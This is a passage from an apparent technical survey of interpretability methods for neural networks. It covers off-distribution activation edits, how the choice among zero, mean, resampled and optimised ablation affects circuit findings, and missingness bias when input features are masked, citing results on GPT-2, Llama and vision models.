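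A set is "patch-closed" if swapping any coordinates between any two members always gives another member. Grant and colleagues show that a set is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. In econometric terms, the joint support must equal the product of the marginal supports.

If every combination is in the set, no swap can produce a state outside it. For the converse, let t₁, t₂, …, t_d be any combination of values that each occur somewhere in the set. For each i, some member has tᵢ as its i-th coordinate. Starting from the member with t₁, we can patch in t₂ from the next member, then t₃, and so on until the state is the chosen combination. By assumption, every patch keeps the state inside the set, so the chosen combination belongs to it.

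If the set is also convex, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes, so balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes all fail. Rotating the axes before swapping, as some methods do, doesn't help with a ball, because a ball has the same shape from every direction.

The theorem shows that some swaps leave the support, but how often this happens depends on the support's shape. For two points drawn uniformly from the disc, swapping one coordinate produces a point outside the disc about 9.5% of the time. If the natural states lie on a slanted line, every swap between two different states produces a point off the line.

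Support is also too coarse a criterion for identifying off-distribution edits. If two strongly correlated activations follow a Gaussian distribution, its support is the whole plane, so no swap can leave it. Many swaps would still produce states that almost never occur naturally. This is the network equivalent of weak overlap, so a useful definition of "off-distribution" has to include very rare states as well as those outside the support.

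### Measured divergence for three methods

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to measure how far real interventions move a model's states. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set of activations would have to move to turn it into another set. Because two samples of natural states also differ a little by chance, the researchers subtracted a baseline, the distance between the original activations and the natural activations that each edit was meant to imitate.

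The test of mean-difference patching used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. This method averages the activations in each of two conditions and adds the difference between the averages to a run, to switch it from one condition to the other. The test used 100 contexts with four token positions each, and the reported distance is averaged over all layers. The test of sparse autoencoders replaced 2,000 activation vectors from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The remaining test, of distributed alignment search, used 1,000 vectors. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation space so that certain directions match the variables of a proposed algorithm, then swaps the coordinates along those directions between runs.

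All three methods exceeded the baseline. Sparse autoencoders did so even though they swap nothing between runs. Their reconstructions are meant to copy the original activations, but the copying errors were enough to shift the cloud. The earth mover's distance compares whole clouds, so we can't use it to tell which individual states left the support or whether later layers responded differently to them.

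An edit can produce the expected output even when the edited states are unnatural. Grant and colleagues also trained a small classifier on artificial activations and fitted two alignments to it. The first, trained only to produce the right outputs, succeeded on 99.7% of edits, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between edited and natural states along the relevant directions. The second, trained to match natural states, had a similar success rate of 99.9%, but its distance was 0.007, less than a quarter of the first's.

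### Four formulas that agree on every natural state

A small invented network shows why researchers leave the support at all. It has two activations, a and b. On every natural input, a lies between 0 and 1 and b is exactly twice a. Here are four formulas that the later layers might use to compute the output from them:

| Formula for the output | Natural state a = 1, b = 2 | Ablated state a = 1, b = 0 | Edit effect (drop in output) |
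|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a + b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a + b + 5·max(0, \|b − 2a\| − 0.5) | 3 | 8.5 | −5.5 |

Substituting b = 2a turns each formula into 3a (the extra term in the last one disappears because |b − 2a| is zero). Natural runs therefore can't distinguish the formulas, however many we collect. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) make the general point that an experiment can't separate hypotheses that agree on every state it reaches.

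Setting b to zero shows how the later layers use the two activations. If the output stays at 3, they ignore b. If it falls to 0, they use only b, and if it falls to 1, they add a and b. The activation b is normally zero whenever a is zero, so resampling b from such an input would produce the same edit. Either way, the edit combines a = 1 with b = 0, which never happens in the unedited network.

The edit misleads in the last formula. The extra term is zero on every natural state and for modest departures from them, so the formula there is identical to a + b, and b adds to the output in natural runs. The ablation raises |b − 2a| to 2, where the extra term contributes 7.5. A researcher who saw the output jump from 3 to 8.5 might conclude that b normally holds the output down. The edit effect of −5.5 is a correct measurement, but its sign is the opposite of b's natural role.

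Ablation can separate mechanisms that natural data can't, because it moves the network outside the support of that data. For the same reason, it can expose behaviour that never occurs naturally. A rule against all off-distribution states would prevent the mistake with the last formula, but it would also make 3a, 1.5b and a + b indistinguishable, so we couldn't tell what b does.

Economists call this problem perfect collinearity. If a survey records both weeks and hours of training, and every week has 40 hours, no regression can divide the effect between them. In the invented network, any output αa + βb with α + 2β = 3 fits the natural data perfectly. Puli and colleagues give an equivalent regression in which every pair of coefficients that sums to 2 fits equally well. Regression software often drops one variable from such data. Here it would report 3a or 1.5b, depending on which variable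 it dropped, and either would fit perfectly.

Natural data do identify the effect of moving a and b together. If a rises by 0.1 and b moves with it, the output rises by 0.3 under all four formulas. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for methods that learn concepts from natural variation in text. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can recover their joint variation but not either one separately.

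Puli and colleagues show that a suitable assumption can replace the missing variation. They treat the outcome as a function of the treatment and the confounder (here a and b), and assume that the function takes the confounder's value only from the confounder's own place in the formula, never by recomputing it from the treatment. With a single treatment variable a that completely determines b, the output could then depend on a only through b, and of the four formulas only 1.5b would remain. Since all four fit the data, only the assumption would rule out the other three. An ablation replaces this assumption with a measurement, but it requires a new assumption about how the later layers respond to a state they never normally receive.

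### The high-dimension objection

In the invented network, the natural states are obvious because they lie on a line. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a researcher sees only a finite sample of them. King and Zeng's convex hull test counts a point as extrapolation if it isn't a weighted average of observed points. This doesn't work as a definition of unnatural states in high dimensions, because almost every new point would count as extrapolation, including natural ones.

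Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, make this case with a theorem and a series of experiments. The theorem, which they take from Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi's work of 1988, concerns N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that one more point from the same ball falls within the hull of the others tends to one if N is larger than

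2^(d/2) / d,

and to zero if N is smaller. At d = 64, the width of one attention head in GPT-2 small, the threshold is about 67 million points. At d = 768, the width of its residual stream, it is roughly 10¹¹³. These figures are only indicative, since the theorem describes a limit and activations don't fill a ball uniformly.

This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains when discussing the same problem. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but 96% of a 64-dimensional ball's volume. A new point is therefore almost certain to be near the edge, where the sample has too few points to surround it.

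The sample size that the hull test needs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, so it can be very large even if natural data occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. For a single curve that winds through many dimensions, the required sample grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though one number is enough to locate a point on the curve. For data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, it did not grow this way, however many dimensions surrounded the subspace. The line b = 2a is flat and one-dimensional, so the hull test would work well there.

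They also tested the internal representations of ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photographs. They picked 10, 20 or 30 dimensions at random from its 512-dimensional representation and counted how many test images fell within the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
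| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 of the 512 dimensions, nearly all the test images count as extrapolation, even though they are as natural as the training images. These models still classify new images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point lies in the hull does not predict how well a model will handle it.

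The objection is right about the hull, and is a stronger version of the one Sambanis and Michaelides raised in political science. The hull also has the opposite problem. The average of a component's natural activations is always inside their hull, but if the activations form two separate clusters, the average may lie in the empty space between them.

The test images came from the same source as the training images, so good performance on them shows that a network can handle new draws from a familiar distribution. It doesn't show that edited states are safe, because an ablation draws from a different distribution. A network could classify every test image correctly and still respond to a = 1, b = 0 in a way unrelated to its normal operation.

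### Judging distance against natural variation

King and Zeng's other check, distance, works better here. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but describes them as not too far outside, with the extent of extrapolation about 27% of the hull's diameter. For ablation, a distance like this is useful when it can be compared with the distances between natural states. If held-out natural states typically lie a certain distance from the nearest recorded ones, an edited state at that distance is unremarkable, and one ten times as far away is off-distribution on any reasonable definition. The result of this comparison depends on the prompts that supply the natural states, so a study has to specify them.

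A fixed cut-off can go badly wrong without this comparison. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. The library fits a Gaussian to each component's activations in clean runs. It then measures how far a patched activation a is from their mean μ by the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix, and by default flags any activation with D above 2. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and about 95% of natural values fall below 2. In d dimensions, however, D² averages d for natural activations. With 64 dimensions a typical natural activation has a D of about 8, so the default would flag practically all of them. A high percentile of D among held-out clean activations would be a better threshold. Even then, the check looks at one component at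 a time, so it covers marginal support only. An activation copied from another natural run would usually pass, whatever the rest of the network was doing.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models arrive at the confidence they express in words, compares its edits with natural variation. It uses three kinds of edit to the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3. After each kind, the cosine similarity between the edited and clean activations was above 0.99 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), and the ratio of their lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of natural activations from 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for length ratio.

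The lengths are clearly ordinary. The cosines are less conclusive, because a value just above 0.99 would be below the natural range. If unrelated trials already have cosines of 0.997 or more, cosine is also barely sensitive to the differences between trials, which must contain the information about confidence. The pattern of effects is a better argument. The edits moved activations by similar amounts at several token positions but changed the model's stated confidence at only one, which general disruption would not explain.

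Neither measure accounts for what later layers do with the displacement. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) analyses a hidden interaction term in activation patching that mixes the patched component's effect with those of other components. The term grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations, but it is zero if the later layers are affine between them, meaning that their output changes at a constant rate from one to the other. A large displacement can therefore be harmless, while a small one can matter if it crosses a point where that rate changes.

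Grant and colleagues account for such bends by counting an edited state as divergent if it either leaves the natural support or switches a ReLU unit (one that outputs zero for any negative input) that natural states of the intended class never switch. In the invented network, the bend is at |b − 2a| = 0.5. Lowering b from 2 to 1.6 while a stays at 1 leaves the support but doesn't reach the bend. The four formulas then give 3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.6, which distinguishes 3a, 1.5b and a + b without activating the extra term. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where the bends are.

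## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled and optimised ablation

Whether an edit leaves the natural distribution depends partly on the value that the researcher writes in. The same choice decides whether premise 1 holds, that the replacement removes the component's information about the input and adds none. Let a(x) be the component's value on prompt x and ã its replacement. Researchers mainly use six methods to choose ã:

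| Method | Replacement ã | Question it answers | State it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the model do the task if the component writes nothing? | A value the component may never take |
| Mean | E[a(X′)] | Can it do without whatever varies between inputs? | An average that may match no real input |
| Resample | a(X′) | What happens if the component reacts to an unrelated prompt? | A real value, usually in a new combination |
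| Gaussian noise | a(x) + Z | Can the model cope with a blurred signal? | A value scattered around the real one, possibly far outside its range |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | Does the component carry the detail that separates x from π(x)? | A real value from a very similar prompt |
| Optimal | a* | How well can the model do with the best fixed value? | Whatever constant does least damage, natural or not |

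X′ is a prompt drawn independently of x, Z is random noise, and π(x) is a copy of x with the relevant detail changed. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, π(x) can be the same sentence with different names.

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set, μ, and a deviation specific to the input:

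a(x) = μ + δ(x).

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation may break the model. Resampling also keeps whatever all the prompts share, but it replaces the original prompt's deviation with another prompt's.

A mean also depends on which inputs go into it. The average that Wang and colleagues used keeps the information that a name comes next, but an average over general web text would lose most of it. An average can even identify a single prompt, because IOI prompts differ in length and the average at the last position of the longest one is just that prompt's own activation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

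### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. They change only that component and require its replacement to be statistically independent of the input, which they call total ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial, because their replacements still depend on the input and may carry some of its information.

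A replacement value that is independent of the input x carries no information about x, but it can still add other information. Li and Janson therefore divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information that later layers needed, and spoofing, which is the harm from information that the replacement inserts. The inserted information can make the model treat x as a different input, or it can conflict with the outputs of other components and give later layers a combination that did not occur in training.

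An invented example, adapted from theirs, shows that the difference can be large. A classifier separates cats from dogs using one activation, which is 9 for every cat and 11 for every dog, and cats and dogs are equally common. Later layers convert this activation into a probability of "dog" that is 1% at 9, 50% at 10 and 99% at 11, so the log-odds rise linearly. Damage is the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ.

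| Replacement | Edited prediction | Average damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10) | 50% dog for every picture | 0.64 |
| Resample (9 or 11) | Unchanged half the time, confidently wrong otherwise | 2.25 |
| Zero | Almost certainly a cat, for every picture | 22.9 |

None of these replacements carries any information about the picture. The mean is also the best constant here, and its 0.64 nats of damage comes from losing the information about which animal is in the picture. The additional damage from resampling and zeroing is spoofing.

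Li and Janson consider this division more useful than asking whether an edit is off-distribution. Almost any internal edit is off-distribution, but such an edit does no harm if later layers treat the old and new values alike. An edit can also spoof without producing anything unnatural. In the example, the resampled values 9 and 11 are both ordinary but still cause confident errors.

Training a network with dropout can make zero a neutral value. Dropout sets random activations to zero, so later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". But Li and Janson note that this produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also favours spreading each computation over many components, which makes the result harder to interpret.

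### The constant that does least damage

Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals. For a constant c, define the average damage as

g(c) = E[L(M(X | do(a = c)), M(X))],

where L measures the difference between the edited and the original prediction. The optimal constant a* is the value of c that minimises g, and the optimal gap is Δ_opt = g(a*).

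No total ablation can do less damage on average. Suppose a method draws its replacement Ã at random, independently of the prompt X. Among the runs in which Ã happens to equal c, the prompts are still a fair sample, so the average damage in those runs is g(c). Averaging over all the values that Ã can take gives

Δ = E[g(Ã)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt,

because no g(c) is smaller than g(a*). The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, where each replacement value goes with a particular prompt.

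There is no formula for the optimal replacement value a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Their reported gaps could therefore be somewhat above the true minimum.

If later layers respond linearly to the component and L is squared distance, the mean is optimal. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and later layers use only its square, which is always 1. The mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the output for every input, even though the activation carries no information that later layers use. Resampling changes nothing, and the optimal gap is zero. Resampling did worse than the mean in the cat-and-dog example but does better here, so neither method is closer to pure deletion in general.

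### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task. They used rank correlation to compare each method with counterfactual ablation; a correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the components in the same order of importance. They regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion because the altered prompt shares most of its words with the original.

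| Method | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

All the total methods delete the same information, so for the median component, spoofing must account for at least two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and at least four-fifths of the damage from resampling. Zero ablation has the most spoofing. It also ranks the components quite differently, so rescaling its scores wouldn't fix them.

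Optimal and counterfactual ablation differ much more on average than at the median. For half of the components, the optimal gap is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. Nearly all of that excess must come from the other half of the components, and probably from a few where names from another sentence badly hurt the model's performance.

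Li and Janson also tested Gaussian noise, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had used in 2022 in causal tracing, a method for finding where models store facts. Researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore one component at a time to see which ones recover the answer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with an optimised constant in place of the subject.

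Differences between layers were also larger with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no window of five attention layers there recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson chose each constant to maximise recovery, which favours high figures. But they did this for every window and measured the results on separate prompts, so the low figures for the middle layers are good evidence that those layers matter little.

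### What the smallest gap measures

The proof shows that any damage beyond Δ_opt from another total ablation is unnecessary. Δ_opt may still include an unknown amount of spoofing, because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, any value a component can take may convey information to later layers. The difference Δ − Δ_opt is therefore a lower bound on the spoofing in the other method.

A constant may also do part of the component's job. Suppose the answer to every test prompt were "Mary". A constant that writes "Mary" could replace a head that copies the name, and Δ_opt would be zero even though the head had been supplying the answer every time. Varying the names fixes this case, but a constant can still supply anything else the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word is a name. Li and Janson interpret a gap near zero as confirming that the component provides no relevant information for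 the task, which is a narrower claim than that the component does nothing.

Δ_opt resembles the value of information in decision theory, which is how much better someone does by seeing a signal than by choosing the best single action without it. The difference is that later layers can't adapt when the signal is removed. Like the effect of training on participants in the job-training survey, Δ_opt is a legitimate estimand but may not be the one a researcher wants. Someone who wants to know what a head writes on every prompt would learn more from zero ablation, despite the spoofing.

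The definition also doesn't require a* to be a natural value. The search might find a constant that no input produces and that happens to trigger a helpful response in later layers. This risk seems greater for circuits, where researchers optimise constants for many components together. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections in the IOI circuit and used optimal constants everywhere else, they found circuits with 32% less loss than under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling.

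Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had built by hand with circuits that a search algorithm found. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one, while under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less. They argue that the hand-built circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the model and so probably contains the important parts, which would mean that the other methods exaggerate its faults. But the same figures could also arise because the tuned constants compensate for parts that the hand-built circuit lacks.

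### How circuit scores change with the method

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the full model's performance remains. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, the connections between them (edges), or complete paths from input to output
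- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean values to a corrupted one
- whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it.

Researchers compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test.

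| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Rises substantially |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Falls, though the difference is statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Falls |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Rises steadily |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of comparing the two averages | Rises substantially |

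When the circuit was defined as edges at specific token positions, its median score was well over 100%, meaning that it favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit in this way. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first than on prompts that mention the correct name first.

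Averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage can hide mismatches on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit keeps 89% of the model's average logit difference. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

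Another of their tests shows spoofing most clearly. It examined a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original study set out to find where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

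Many papers now rescale such scores, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(C) is the circuit's performance, m(M) the full model's, and m(∅) the performance with everything ablated. This normalisation makes scores easier to compare between tasks, but the replacement value also affects m(∅). Suppose a circuit names the right sport 60% of the time and the full model always does. If m(∅) is 33%, as with mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness is 40%. If m(∅) is zero, as with resampling, its faithfulness is 60%.

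### Whether each question has one right ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit. Their clearest evidence comes from two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to decide which edges belonged to the true circuits, then tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, and the algorithms missed some of those edges. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits using resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges, each algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly.

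A connection that supplies the same position codes on every input belongs to the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. They write, "The ablation partly determines the task." For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to find everything the model needs to answer, including whatever makes it output a name, and mean ablation to find how it picks the name.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that each clear enough question has one correct ablation method. In this reader's view, zero ablation is right for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Mean ablation is only a way to approximate resampling with less compute, and resampling itself approximates the model's typical behaviour over a set of inputs. One of the paper's authors agreed that the question should determine the method, but not that the mean is only an approximation. The author argued that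 a single resampled value takes no more compute than the mean, and that it pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer.

Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once. If the quantity of interest is an average over many resampled runs, the experimenter instead runs the model on each activation and averages the outputs. The two procedures agree if later layers are linear, but they can differ widely otherwise. In the cat-and-dog example, mean ablation gives "50% dog" for every picture. Averaging the predictions from many resampled runs gives the same 50%, but averaging the damage from those runs gives 2.25 nats instead of 0.64. Experimenters therefore need to specify what they are averaging as well as which inputs they are averaging over. The choice of inputs matters because a mean over web text may behave much like zero ablation on the IOI task.

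Even a counterfactual prompt involves a choice about what to test. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that if the altered indirect object identification (IOI) prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the correct name to a random name, rather than how it produces the correct name.

### Evidence from newer models

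The 2024 studies mainly used GPT-2 small and a few other small models. Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values for circuit discovery on four models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They ran the same search algorithm with each type of value and measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is the best score. For IOI on GPT-2, counterfactual values scored 0.03, means 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were much closer, at 0.15 for counterfactual values, 0.18 for means and 0.16 for optimal constants.

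This is weak evidence against optimal ablation. The evaluation used counterfactual values, so, as Mueller and colleagues say, circuits found with those values should be expected to do best. Li and Janson also recommend learning the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues learned them separately because joint training took too much compute. One of their tests avoids the first problem by using a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On that test, the scores for identifying the true connections (1 is best) were 0.78 for means, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for counterfactual values.

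Several recent studies report that the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons. Their main conclusions held with both methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1 8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference within the spread between runs.

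*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why. It found correlations between zero and mean ablation of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the highest correlations, mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so replacing an activation with its mean was almost the same as setting it to zero. GPT-2's means were often far from zero. The study appears to have averaged over all units together, so individual units might still have larger means. If this explanation is right, agreement between zero and mean ablation shows only that the two replacements are alike, and both could spoof later layers in the same way. Li and Janson's figure for zero ablation may then also be unusually bad because they used GPT-2.

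The choice still matters when a study has to rank components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads on the IOI task by ablating them one at a time, and the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. Random values drawn independently of the input, with the same mean and spread as the head's real activations, gave 0.699. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore used zero ablation, but treated a large drop as evidence only that the model depends on the heads when nothing replaces them.

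The choice of replacement value makes the largest difference when researchers replace most of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a network with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the components that contributed most to individual predictions. Replacing these components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only these components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

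Zero ablation was the most damaging method in Li and Janson's tests of single components, but here it makes the circuit look best. Oskin's explanation is that most contributions within this model lower the logit of the token it eventually predicts. These opposing contributions are about twenty times as large as the net contribution in the token's favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them, so the predicted token can have a higher logit than in the intact model. If this explanation is right, the higher survival rate is weak evidence about the circuit.

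*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in circuits for completing Python documentation. The study found its circuits using counterfactual replacement values, then tested them with mean values. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3 1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2 3B, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate after a change of method generally kept most of the model, which fits the idea that the replacement value matters more as researchers ablate more connections.

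A stricter test requires a circuit to keep working under many different replacements. Under causal scrubbing, a testing method from 2022, the circuit must still work when a component that researchers call irrelevant is set to any value it takes on the training data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trained models with most of their weights set to zero, found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It used the mean and acknowledged that this is a weaker test.

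*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports how much its results depend on the method. It measures the effects of removing a fixed set of heads and of patching them in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every method. Such a comparison can show that a result is fragile, but agreement between methods is informative only if their replacements really differ. The size of the edit also needs checking. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by an amount that varies between prompts and that the researcher doesn't choose.

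## Masking input features: blanks, permutations and retraining

Masking part of an input raises the same difficulty as ablating a component. Premise 1 requires a replacement that removes information and adds none, but a network has no input value that means "nothing here" unless it learned one in training. An image classifier processes a black square used as a mask like any other black square, and some objects in photographs contain black squares.

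### Blank patches as evidence

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blank patches affect a classifier's predictions. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides filters over a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers had to paint the missing patches black. A vision transformer treats each patch as a token, so they could leave out the missing patches' tokens.

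As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer classified the same photograph as a flatworm or, at worst, a sea slug.

Lost information can't explain most of this, because the ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours produced similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still retains information about the original content.

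The comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removing patches. When the researchers painted patches black for the transformer too, its bias was much smaller than the ResNet's but larger than with dropped tokens, so the architecture accounts for part of the difference. A shortened list of tokens is also unlike anything in the transformer's training, so its stable predictions show only that it tolerates such inputs.

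Missingness bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular attribution method, masks random sets of patches, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and ranks the patches by their weights. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top patches under two different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. Masking the top patches also changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast whether the ranking was LIME's or random, so this common test was no use for separating good explanations from worthless ones.

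Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the same bias in medical images, text and tables. They measure it as

D_KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs).

If a classifier labels 50% of clean brain scans "tumour" but only 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats. Spoofing and deletion can't be told apart from this number alone, since a mask that hides a tumour should make "healthy" more common. But Sridhar and colleagues found a skew towards "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

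One text experiment replaced words in medical exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the placeholder "UNKWORDS". Deleting a word avoids the placeholder but can still add information. For example, deleting "not" from "The scan was not normal" leaves a natural sentence with the opposite meaning.

Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its output. If z is the vector of logits, the corrected logits are Wz + b, where W and b are fitted to make the prediction on a masked input match the original prediction on the clean one. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues report that the correction consistently reduces the bias and is competitive with retraining the whole network. Where such a simple correction works, the masked logits must still have contained much of the information about the class. However, the resulting explanations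 describe the classifier together with its correction.

### Remove and retrain

An older remedy is to make blanks familiar to the network by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to test attribution methods in this way:

1. Train a classifier, and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
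2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five such networks.
5. Compare the result with that of a random ranking. A good attribution method should cause a larger loss of accuracy.

To show why retraining matters, they replaced a random 90% of pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50 both ways.

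| Test | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.68% | – |
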